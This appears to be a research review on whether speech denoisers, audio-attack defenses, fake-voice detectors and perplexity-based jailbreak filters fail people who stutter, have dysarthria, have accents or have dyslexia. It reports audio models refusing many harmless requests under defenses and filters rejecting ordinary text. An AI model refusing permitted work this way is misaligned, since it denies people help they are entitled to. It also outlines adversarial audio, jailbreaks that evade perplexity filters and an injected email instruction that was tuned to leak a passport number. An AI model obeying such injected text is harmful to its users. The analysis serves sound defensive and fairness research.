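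But other denoisers give similar results. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, tested five and also asked 20 people to write down what they heard. The table gives the share of words each got right.

| Listener | Noisy audio | Best of five denoisers | Worst of five denoisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet (older recognizer) | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
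| wav2vec2 (older recognizer) | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Parakeet | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |

Denoising mostly helped the two older recognizers, which helps explain why so many systems include it. People, Parakeet and Whisper did worse with all five denoisers. Parakeet and Whisper probably did worse because their developers trained them on huge amounts of noisy audio but hardly any denoised audio. People understood the fewest words after SGMSE+, a diffusion model whose output got the highest automatic rating for sound quality. The listening test used only 30 recordings of about 11 seconds each, but the drop for SGMSE+ is large.

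Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found the same with SAM-Audio, a newer model that extracts the sound described in a written prompt, in this case speech. They ran recordings through it before passing them to five sizes of Whisper. On 929 clips from Bengali travel videos, the largest Whisper's word error rate rose from 65.8% to 77.4%. On 824 noisy English clips, the error rate of a smaller version, Whisper base, rose from 10.5% to 21.7%, although denoising brought the audio closer, on average, to the clean originals.

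Errors rose after denoising in all ten comparisons, but six are weak evidence because the error rate was already above 100%. In English, it was above 100% even with the largest Whisper model, which suggests a problem with the setup. The other four don't show how accents affect the results, because the two languages came from entirely different recordings.

A denoiser that harms people with dysarthria may therefore be harming all its users. To learn whether it harms these speakers more than others, a study has to run speech from both groups through the same denoiser and recognizer.

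### Dysarthric speech

*Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (de Groot, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests denoising on dysarthric speech. There was reason to hope it would help, because an earlier study had found that diffusion models remove some of the acoustic signs of dysarthria. The output might therefore be closer to the speech used to train recognizers.

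The study compared two diffusion models, SGMSE and StoRM, with Noisereduce, a simple program first used on animal calls. Noisereduce has no neural network. It estimates the level of steady noise at each frequency and turns down any sound that does not rise above it. The recognizer was Whisper Turbo. The recordings came from TORGO, which was also used in the 2025 test of commercial recognizers, and from UASpeech, which has single words from 15 people with dysarthria and 13 without. The table gives character error rates, which work like word error rates but count letters, and can also exceed 100%.

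| Recordings | Speakers | Original | Noisereduce | StoRM | SGMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech, words | Typical | 9.3% | 9.9% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| UASpeech, words | Dysarthric | 165.2% | 104.5% | 115.2% | 133.6% |
| TORGO, words | Typical | 18.2% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| TORGO, words | Dysarthric | 85.6% | 77.2% | 89.7% | 83.1% |
| TORGO, sentences | Typical | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
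| TORGO, sentences | Dysarthric | 22.7% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 40.9% |

The added burden is clearest on the sentences. Noisereduce raised the error rate by 15.5 points for people with dysarthria and by 0.1 for typical speakers, an added burden of 15.4 points. The added burden was 17.1 points for StoRM and 17.9 for SGMSE.

On single words, by contrast, Noisereduce lowered the error rate from 165.2% to 104.5%. De Groot and colleagues suggest this is likely because removing noise makes weak speech sounds easier to detect. The UASpeech recordings contain steady background noise, the kind Noisereduce removes. However, a rate of 104.5% still means more errors than letters. Part of the drop may come from Whisper writing fewer long strings of invented text, which is an improvement but doesn't mean it recognized more words correctly.

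It is less clear why denoising made recognition of sentences worse. The paper suggests that Whisper's knowledge of likely word sequences already does what a denoiser would. That could explain why denoising did not help, but not why errors rose by two-thirds or more. The paper also suggests that the denoisers distort sounds the recognizer depends on, which fits the increase better.

Results by severity are available only for a second experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on the same kind of recordings it would be tested on. They fine-tuned one version on the original audio and one on the output of each denoiser. Fine-tuning reduced errors far more than any denoiser had. With fine-tuning on the original audio, the average error rate for dysarthric speakers fell from 165.2% to 43.0% on UASpeech and from 39.1% to 19.3% on TORGO. The next table shows how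 much denoising helped or hurt after fine-tuning.

| Speakers | Original | Noisereduce | StoRM | SGMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech, very low intelligibility | 64.4% | 65.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| UASpeech, low | 44.8% | 45.7% | 48.3% | 49.7% |
| UASpeech, middle | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| UASpeech, high | 30.2% | 30.1% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| TORGO, severe dysarthria | 30.0% | 31.3% | 38.4% | 32.4% |
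| TORGO, moderate to severe | 18.1% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| TORGO, moderate | 15.1% | 15.0% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
| TORGO, mild | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 5.3% |

Every denoiser made results worse for the people who are hardest to understand, by up to 8.4 points. For people with milder dysarthria or clearer speech, the best denoiser helped by at most 1.5 points. TORGO has only eight speakers with dysarthria, so differences of a point or less between its rows mean very little. The harm to the speakers who are hardest to understand appears in both collections, which makes it more credible.

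In a small test with 11 listeners for one collection and 12 for the other, denoising generally raised ratings of sound quality at all levels of dysarthria, and SGMSE usually received the highest ratings. A developer who listened to a few samples would probably conclude that the denoiser was working.

Noise is still a problem for people with dysarthria. Tetzloff, Yoho and colleagues (2026), in *Background noise inhibits listeners' use of contextual cues for dysarthric speech*, tested two groups of 50 listeners. They used sentence context about equally well to understand dysarthric speech in quiet and typical speech in noise, but context helped them much less when the speech was both dysarthric and noisy. A denoiser that removed the noise and left the speech intact could therefore help these speakers more than others. None of the denoisers that de Groot and colleagues tested did this for sentences.

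One compromise is to denoise only recordings whose estimated intelligibility falls below a threshold. *DENOASR* (Rai, 2024) did this and reduced the difference in word error rates between men and women across several collections. The same rule could harm recognition of dysarthric speech, because it would tend to select the most severely affected speakers, who lost the most from denoising in the fine-tuning experiment.

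### Stuttered speech

A denoiser might remove the repeated syllables in stuttered speech, or the faint sounds of someone struggling to start a word. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*. They trained a program to detect five kinds of stuttering in three-second podcast clips, then tested it after various kinds of audio processing. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real events that the program finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

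Denoising with a method like Noisereduce lowered a program's F1 score for detecting silent blocks by 10.6 points, from 63.8. The score fell by 3.3 points for repeated sounds and 1.8 for repeated words, so the repetitions mostly remained. Much of the loss for blocks came from a shift in the program's output scores. The loss shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers chose a new decision threshold on processed audio.

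A full processing chain did more damage. It denoised the audio, evened out its loudness, compressed it, and then cut everything a speech detector classed as silence. That last step removed nearly half of the recording's length. F1 for blocks fell by 17.3 points. A new threshold recovered most of that loss, but the program's underlying ability to tell clips with blocks from clips without them stayed well below its original level, even after retraining.

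The processing was simulated, and a stutter detector differs from a speech recognizer. Losing a block matters mainly to users who need a verbatim record, such as speech therapists. Toyin and colleagues argue that systems that smooth out stuttering should say so openly, and the same could apply to denoisers. Pattanayak and colleagues did not test whether denoising also affects endpointing. If a denoiser turns the strained, near-silent sound of a block into clean silence, a voice assistant may decide sooner that the person has finished speaking.

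### Altering audio to stop attacks

An attacker can add a faint signal to a recording so that people hear an ordinary sentence and the machine responds to something else. Because this signal depends on fine detail, a defender can try to destroy it by slightly degrading all incoming audio, for example by denoising it, compressing it, or adding random noise.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used such changes to detect attacks. The work is now mainly of historical interest because the recognizers it protected are long out of date, but the idea is still useful. The system transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after altering it, and flags the recording as an attack if the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold. If an honest request is transcribed as "turn off the lights" the first time and "turn of the lights" the second, one character out of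 19 has changed, a difference of about 5%. In one of the paper's attacks, the recognizer first wrote "hey google", but after most of the alterations it wrote "this is no place for you", which was what the speaker had said.

The paper tested five alterations:

- Quantization rounds each measurement of the sound wave to one of a few levels. With 6 bits there are 64 levels, so anything quieter than about 1.5% of the maximum rounds to zero.
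- Downsampling keeps fewer measurements per second and then fills in the missing ones by estimation. Going from 16,000 to 6,000 a second removes everything above 3,000 hertz, including much of the hiss in "s" and "f".
- Filtering finds the typical center of the recording's frequencies and turns down the sounds far above and below it.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches, and then reconstructs a sound wave from them. Some fine detail never comes back.
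- Linear predictive coding describes the vocal tract as a filter, keeps only the filter's settings, and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through it. The result resembles a whisper.

At their best settings, these detectors distinguished attacks from benign recordings with 83% to 100% accuracy, depending on the alteration and the attack. The benign recordings were 100 clips from Common Voice, and the paper did not break down the results by type of speaker.

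All five rely on an honest person's transcript barely changing when the audio changes a little. The paper notes that strong compression can change honest transcripts substantially. For some voices, milder compression may be enough to do this. A quiet voice loses more to rounding than a loud one, unless the system amplifies it first. Downsampling removes high frequencies, so a person whose "s" is already weak has less of that sound left.

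Newer defenses protect models that take in speech directly. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested several on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. Denoising alone raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. The paper's own method, activation patching, runs the recording and a denoised copy through the model, then replaces the internal values that the attack disturbs most with those from the denoised copy.

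They also measured how much each defense worsens results for honest users. The first two columns below are word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so lower is better. "Clean" covers the half of readers whom an early recognizer transcribed more accurately, and "other" covers the rest. The last column is the average score, from 1 to 10, that a language model gave Qwen2-Audio's answers to questions about a variety of recordings.

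| Defense | Word errors, clean | Word errors, other | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Random noise, weak (5/255) | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Random noise, medium (15/255) | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| Random noise, strong (25/255) | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Patching, audio part of the model (10% of values) | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
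| Patching, language part of the model (5% of values) | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |
| Adding a constant to audio values (0.1%) | 85.93% | 90.68% | 5.97 |

Patching the language part barely reduces the model's usefulness for typical readers, but it requires running the model three times. To measure how well patching stops attacks, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original clean recording, which a real system would not have. This makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. They used a denoised copy only when measuring usefulness.

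Adding weak random noise as a defense raised the error rate by 4.6 points for readers whose speech was already easier to recognize and by 16.1 points for those whose speech was harder. This gap appeared even though the readers were ordinary volunteers reading books aloud, probably with few speech disorders among them.

Other kinds of defense also hurt harmless users. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on harmless requests in computer-generated speech. The average refusal rate rose from 17.1% with no defense to 30.7% with an input guard and 46.1% with a defensive prompt.

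### Would these defenses fail atypical speakers?

Neither Hussain and colleagues nor Djanibekov and colleagues report results for dysarthric, stuttered or accented speech. Others may have tested this, but the best available evidence is indirect.

SPIRIT's denoiser is the same algorithm as Noisereduce. It raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate by 0.8 to 1.6 points on audiobook readings, and it raised Whisper's character error rate by 15.5 points on TORGO sentences spoken by people with dysarthria. The models and measures differ, so the ratio between the two increases is not very meaningful. But a security team that tested its denoiser only on audiobook readings such as LibriSpeech would see a small increase in errors and could miss a large one for people with dysarthria.

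The TORGO figures also allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a detector like WaveGuard used Noisereduce as its alteration. For typical speakers, the transcripts had 1.3 character errors per 100 characters before denoising and 1.4 after it, so the two transcripts can differ from each other by at most 2.7 characters per 100. For dysarthric speakers, the error rates were 22.7 and 38.2, so the two transcripts must differ by at least 15.5 per 100. On average, then, honest sentences from people with dysarthria would produce a difference more than five times as large, and the detector treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

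This does not give a false positive rate, because a few very inaccurate transcripts could account for much of the average, and that rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Hussain and colleagues also divide by the length of the longer transcript, which would change the numbers somewhat. There is no similar evidence for downsampling and quantization, only reasons to expect that quiet or imprecise speech would suffer more.

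The effect of patching is harder to predict. Because patching replaces only a small share of the model's internal values, it may do less damage than feeding the model denoised audio, as it did for the audiobook readers. But the replacement values come from the denoised copy, so if the denoiser has turned one word into another, some of that error could carry over. For stuttering and accents, there isn't even indirect evidence, because none of these denoising studies measured how well a recognizer transcribes either kind of speech before and after denoising.

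## Do fake-voice detectors reject people who stutter?

Nobody has convincingly shown that fake-voice detectors reject people who stutter. In the main study of the question, the average error rate of six detectors rose from 5.29% to 36.31% when stuttered speech replaced the fluent speech in a standard test. But the same detectors had an even higher average error rate on fluent volunteers from another collection, so the change of recordings, rather than the stuttering, could explain the whole rise. The evidence that some detectors reject certain accents is a little stronger. There seem to be no tests on dysarthric speech.

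### How a detector scores a voice

Some telephone services confirm a caller's identity with speaker verification, which checks whether the caller's voice matches the account holder's. A good voice clone can pass this check, so verification systems also need to check whether a human produced the speech, as King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*.

Current detectors have two parts. The first extracts features, which are numbers that describe the recording, such as the strength of each frequency at each moment. The second, a classifier trained on recordings labeled human or fake, uses these numbers to score how likely the speech is to be computer-generated. Many newer detectors take their features from a large network, such as wav2vec 2.0, that has already learned general patterns of speech from real recordings.

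The classifier can learn to use anything that separates the two sets of recordings, even if it has nothing to do with voices. *Listening Between the Lines* (2024) reports that the most useful frequencies for detection were above 6,000 hertz, where there is no verbal content. Early detectors also relied too much on the length of silences, according to *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025), which could hurt people whose blocks leave long silences. Some detectors instead use a form of outlier detection, which may flag real speech as fake if speech like it is rare in the training data.

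King thinks natural speech probably contains more irregular vibration of the vocal cords than synthetic speech does, so a detector might instead be more likely to classify an unsteady voice as human.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy with the equal error rate. Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 fake recordings and flags every score above a threshold:

| Threshold | Human recordings flagged | Fakes missed |
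|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 15 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the two error rates are equal, so the equal error rate is 8%. Random guessing would give 50%. If no threshold makes the rates exactly equal, researchers average the two rates at the threshold where they are closest. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) defines the equal error rate this way.

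Researchers calculate the equal error rate by picking a threshold for each test set after seeing the right answers, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance.

### The stuttering result

Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors in *FairSSD*. Two worked directly on the sound wave, two on a picture of its frequencies over time, and two on hand-designed features. The training recordings came from ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark. Its test set has 7,355 human recordings and about 64,000 fakes from 13 speech generators, 11 of which do not appear in the training set.

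For the stuttering test, the researchers kept the fakes and replaced the human recordings with 21,855 clips from SEP-28k, a collection of podcast excerpts featuring people who stutter. The equal error rate rose for every detector. It ranged from 18.16% for Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the only one built on wav2vec 2.0, to 49.05% for LFCC-GMMs, an older design that did little better than guessing.

The study also reports three false positive rates for the stuttered clips, each at a threshold fixed beforehand on the ASVspoof test set. They differ in how strict the detector is:

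- The first threshold is the one that gave equal error rates on ASVspoof. On average, the detectors flagged 81.87% of the stuttered clips as fake.
- The second is the one that wrongly flagged 8% of ASVspoof's human recordings. The average for stuttered clips was 87.32%.
- The third is the one that missed 8% of ASVspoof's fakes. The average was 70.97%.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that detectors are unfair to speakers with impairments. Taken alone, the figures look bad for the detectors, since a bank using any of these thresholds would reject most of the clips.

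### Is the stutter to blame?

Besides stuttering, the podcast clips differ from the ASVspoof recordings in microphones, rooms and audio compression, and the podcast speakers converse instead of reading sentences aloud. Any of these differences could make a detector fail.

The study offers a way to check this, because it also tested for differences by gender, age and accent, using about 0.9 million human recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of mostly read sentences. The researchers built 28 test sets, matched the groups within each comparison for size and for the other two characteristics, and paired every set with the same ASVspoof fakes. They did not choose any of these sets for stuttering. The table compares equal error rates for the stuttered clips with those for Americans in their 20s.

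| Detector | ASVspoof, fluent | Podcasts, stuttering | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.2% | 18.2% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Spec-ResNet | 10.1% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 63.2% |
| PS3DT | 4.5% | 22.4% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 3.7% | 49.1% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 11.6% | 46.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| Mean | 5.3% | 36.3% | 40.1% | 42.3% |

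Four of the six detectors did better on the stuttered podcasts than on fluent Americans in their 20s. The mean for the six detectors was between about 38% and 45% across the Common Voice groups, higher in every fluent group than for the stuttered clips. At the first threshold, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 77% of the women's recordings and 81% of the men's, compared with 82% of the stuttered clips. LFCC-GMMs flagged every fluent recording in both groups. These detectors had learned to recognize the human recordings in ASVspoof and did poorly on nearly everyone else's.

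Wav2Vec2-AASIST is an important exception because it is by far the most accurate of the six detectors and the closest to newer designs. Its equal error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for stuttered podcasts than for fluent Americans in their 20s. At the first threshold, it flagged 70% of the stuttered clips and 27% to 29% of the fluent recordings.

But Common Voice is not a perfect control either, since its volunteers mostly read single sentences, while podcast guests talk freely. To measure how much the type of speech matters, Kwok and colleagues tested three detectors that, like Wav2Vec2-AASIST, use a version of wav2vec 2.0 and were trained on ASVspoof 2019, one of them with extra data. The table gives the equal error rate for each type of human speech, averaged over 164 sets of fakes.

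| Human speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer | Wav2Vec-TCM | Wav2Vec-SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read news sentences | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Meetings, headset microphone | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Celebrity interviews, first set | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Celebrity interviews, second set | 22% | 15% | 12% |

Error rates on the interviews, which were not selected for stuttering, ranged from 12% to 22%. The 18.2% for stuttered podcasts is within that range. The two studies used different fakes, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary conversation could account for all of Wav2Vec2-AASIST's extra errors.

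On average, then, none of the reported rise can be attributed to stuttering. The best detector has a 14-point excess that may come from stuttering, the podcast recordings or both. A real effect could also be hidden. Yadav and colleagues removed clips with poor audio, music or only silence, but they do not mention removing clips in which the person spoke fluently. If many remained, they would dilute any effect of the stutter. Comparing fluent and stuttered clips of the same person from the same podcast would avoid both problems.

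### Accents

The evidence on accents is stronger because all the groups come from Common Voice. At the first threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged these shares of human recordings by speakers in their 20s:

| Accent | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 27.4% |
| American | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| British | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 21.8% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 55.1% |

South Asian speakers were flagged at the highest rate among both women and men, and the rate for South Asian women was higher than the rate for stuttered podcasts. Australian men were flagged least of all, but Australian women were flagged more than twice as often as Canadian women. Accent alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. The study counts recordings, not speakers, so a few prolific volunteers with unusual microphones may have skewed some of the results.

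The other detectors don't show a consistent pattern. Spec-ResNet and LFCC-GMMs had their lowest equal error rates on South Asian speakers, though both did worse than guessing on every accent.

### Newer detectors

Later studies report much lower error rates, but they mostly cover groups other than people with atypical speech. In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors, all using a version of wav2vec 2.0, on 1,250 human recordings and 236,000 fakes in Czech, English, French, German and Spanish. The detectors' equal error rates ranged from 7.56% to 15.37%.

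The detectors tended to do worse with older voices. One detector's equal error rate was 12.30% for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 20.27% for those over 70. The researchers interpret this as a weakness in catching fakes of older people, which would leave them less protected against impersonation but would not cause their real voices to be rejected. Differences between languages were statistically significant only for the fakes. The human recordings came from 50 experienced public speakers at the European Parliament, so the study provides very little evidence about people who stutter or have dysarthria.

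Lopez and colleagues at Intel tested their own detector on human recordings labeled by age, gender, ethnicity, location and first language. They found no sign of bias, and the few errors were on recordings of much lower quality. This is encouraging for people with accents, although the paper gives no error rates by group. On other test sets, the detector generally made more errors on short or noisy recordings, which could matter for people who speak in brief phrases because speaking tires them.

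*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant commercial test. Three of the four authors work for Resemble AI, which sells the detector, and the fourth works for Deutsche Telekom. They tested the detector on 5,120 human recordings and 5,120 fakes, all in American English. It caught 99.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human recordings. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between men and women, younger and older speakers, and the eastern and western United States.

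Those comparisons pool human recordings with fakes, which makes differences in wrongful rejection look smaller. Accuracy was 98.7% for eastern speakers and 97.7% for western speakers. If the detector caught fakes of both groups equally well, it wrongly flagged about 2% of real recordings of eastern speakers and 4% of those of western speakers. The recordings were of much higher quality than telephone audio, and the paper does not mention speakers with a speech impairment.

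*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that fairness research on fake-voice detectors is recent and has focused on gender. *DeepFense* (2026) also considers audio quality and language. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that denoising can affect detection. A denoiser placed before a detector could therefore change which callers the detector flags.

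The closest evidence for dysarthria comes from a human listener. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), a speech-language pathologist mistook 30% of cloned dysarthric recordings for real ones and recognized the dysarthria in all of them. Fraudsters could therefore clone such voices convincingly, so a bank could not safely exempt every caller who sounds dysarthric from its checks.

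### What a false alarm would mean on the telephone

Müller and colleagues write that companies increasingly use detectors to protect phone calls and voice authentication, and that a key use is monitoring live calls. They do not describe what happens to a caller the detector flags.

If the detector wrongly flagged a random 3% of real callers' calls, someone who called 20 times would have a 46% chance of being flagged at least once. But if false alarms depend on the voice, a few customers could fail on nearly every call.

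In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue that detectors should not be the main gate for financial transactions or authentication. They reanalyzed Kwok and colleagues' results and found that errors rose sharply with fakes from 2024, especially in meetings, interviews and social media recordings. They add that developers often cannot get recordings of bank calls to train on, for legal or practical reasons. They recommend using a detector to trigger further checks, with thresholds suited to each setting.

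Having an employee listen to the caller may not help much. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analyzed judgments by 1,768 people and found that they were less accurate on real recordings than on most types of fake. An employee who knows that the software has flagged a call may be even more inclined to doubt a real voice.

Berisha and colleagues also suggest asking callers to answer challenges, and using a second channel for confirmation. A spoken challenge would require more speech from people who may find speaking tiring, while a code sent to the customer's phone would not.

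## Do perplexity filters reject dyslexic spelling?

Perplexity filters probably reject some dyslexic spelling, but nobody seems to have measured how much. One misspelled word can raise a text's perplexity several times over. The risk is greatest for short requests and for filters that score a text in small pieces. In a 2023 test, such filters rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. The best-documented current filter has a much higher threshold and probably rejects few misspelled requests. Detectors of AI-written text also use perplexity, but they flag writing that is too predictable, and they are known to wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language.

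### How the filter scores a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates a probability, given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the token is, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,100 scores about 7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average score over all N tokens:

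perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of the filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The whole-prompt filter calculates one perplexity for the entire request and rejects the request if it is above a threshold. The windowed filter splits the request into chunks of, say, ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk's perplexity is above the threshold. The windowed filter makes it harder for an attacker to hide a short string of gibberish in a long, otherwise normal request.

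### What three misspelled words do to the score

Suppose a request has ten words, each a single token that scores 3 nats, so its perplexity is about 20. Then suppose the writer misspells three of the words. Language models have single tokens for common words but usually not for misspellings, so "tomoro" might become three tokens. If each misspelled word becomes three tokens of 7 nats, the request has seven tokens at 3 nats and nine at 7. The average is 5.25 nats, which is a perplexity of about 191. The table shows how the score changes with the length of the text and the type of filter. The last two rows assume that the misspelled words are next to each other.

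| What the filter scores | Tokens | Average (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, spelled correctly | 10 | 3.00 | 20 |
| The request with three misspelled words | 16 | 5.25 | 191 |
| The misspelled request plus 40 ordinary tokens | 56 | 3.64 | 38 |
| The worst ten-token window of that longer text | 10 | 6.60 | 735 |
| The worst twenty-token window of that longer text | 20 | 4.80 | 122 |

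A whole-prompt filter with a perplexity threshold of 100 would reject the short misspelled request and accept the long one, although both contain the same three errors. Checking ten-token windows instead removes the protection of length. If two correct words separated each misspelled word from the next, the perplexity of the worst window would be 221 instead of 735, so a person whose errors come in clusters is at more risk than one whose errors are spread out.

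These figures are invented, and 7 nats for every piece may be too high, because the first pieces of a misspelled word often make the last one easy to guess. But real examples show effects of a similar size. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Adding one letter raised the perplexity more than sevenfold, while reversing the meaning less than doubled it.

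### How many ordinary requests do these filters reject?

Jain and colleagues tested their filters with five open models from 2023, each of which calculated the perplexity of its own input. Each attack was a harmful request followed by 20 tokens of optimized gibberish. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no attack string added. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the collection. By design, neither filter rejected any of these requests, and both caught practically every attack.

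Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. On average, 93.71% of the instructions passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.13% passed the windowed one. The results depended heavily on which model calculated the score. The windowed filter rejected 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco. They called the method "heavy-handed" and said that dropping one in ten harmless requests "would be untenable". They considered it more promising for selecting requests for further treatment, such as paraphrasing, than for rejecting them.

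The instructions were not chosen for their spelling, so these figures don't directly measure how the filters treat dyslexic spelling. But they show that filters with this kind of threshold reject a good deal of text that wasn't meant as an attack.

A year later, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that perplexity filters are appealing because legitimate inputs are rarely improbable, so the false positive rate is low. They cited the 2023 study as evidence that the filters work, but not its finding about ordinary instructions. A 2024 survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel*, took the opposite view, citing another 2023 study, by Alon and Kamfonas, in which perplexity alone could produce a high false positive rate.

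How many harmless requests a perplexity filter rejects depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs just above the most improbable readable request in one collection. NVIDIA based its threshold on attacks instead, and its check on the beginning and end of a request defaults to 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 attack prompts. This setting catches 49 of the 50 and wrongly flags 0.04% of the harmless texts NVIDIA tried. Misspelled writing probably has a perplexity between those of ordinary prose and optimized gibberish, so a threshold just above ordinary prose would reject much more of it than one just below the gibberish.

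NVIDIA's threshold corresponds to an average of about 7.5 nats per token. Even the worst window in the example above, where nine of ten tokens belong to misspelled words, stays well below it. The check also ignores requests of 20 words or fewer, so it spares the short requests that fare worst under a whole-prompt filter. If people with dyslexia had written a tenth of NVIDIA's harmless texts, the check could have flagged at most 0.4% of their texts. It is unclear how much misspelled writing NVIDIA's texts contain, so the true rate for heavily misspelled requests could be higher.

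The check may disadvantage people who misspell because it calculates perplexity with GPT-2 large, a model from 2019. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect AI-written text, found that replacing a newer model with GPT-2 raised the false positive rate by about 6 percentage points, and pointed to GPT-2's smaller and less varied training data. A model trained on less informal writing will probably assign higher perplexity to common misspellings.

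NVIDIA's other perplexity check flags long, predictable text, so dyslexic writers may get fewer false alarms from it than other people do. It divides the length of a request by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. A text of 2,000 characters with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the check flags it. If misspellings double the perplexity, the score drops to 50 and the text passes.

### Are such filters in use now?

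Perplexity filters are available, but there is no public count of the systems that use them. NVIDIA's are off until a developer adds them to the configuration. The company's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a faster and cheaper alternative to having a language model examine every request. In its example, the system answers a request that ends in gibberish with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and never calls a language model. A person whose spelling set off the filter would get no hint that spelling was the problem.

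LLM-Guard, another toolkit, includes a trained classifier that scans for gibberish. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it as a defense and calls the toolkit popular. Both versions of the perplexity filter remain standard baselines in research. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), for example, tried windows from 20 tokens down to one. With a one-token window, a text's score is that of its most surprising token, so a single bad misspelling could decide the outcome.

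In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5 models against prompt injections hidden in emails. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails. At that threshold, it caught 69% to 75% of the attacks that contained gibberish and none of the attacks in readable English. The researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false positives. They do not mention misspelled prose, but the same reasoning applies to it.

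In this setup, the filter scores the incoming email, not the user's request. If it flags an email, the assistant refuses to respond. The person harmed may therefore be a sender with dyslexia who has never used the assistant and does not learn why nobody answered.

The filters' main weakness is that attackers can now use fluent language instead of gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them, and 346 of the attempts succeeded. This weakens the case for accepting any false positives from such a filter, at least where it works alone. Other toolkits rely on a different kind of check. OpenAI's, for instance, uses a language model to judge whether a request is a jailbreak, and the developer sets the confidence required to block it.

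Odd spelling can still be a security risk. Google researchers started with an injected instruction meant to make Gemini 2.0 send out a user's passport number. They repeatedly removed vowels and changed capital letters at random, keeping the changes that worked best. The instruction's success rate on new conversations rose from 4% to 32%, and the most successful version contained "replacd" and "nmber". Dyslexic writers also leave out letters, so a filter strict enough to stop this attack by its spelling alone would probably block some of their writing too.

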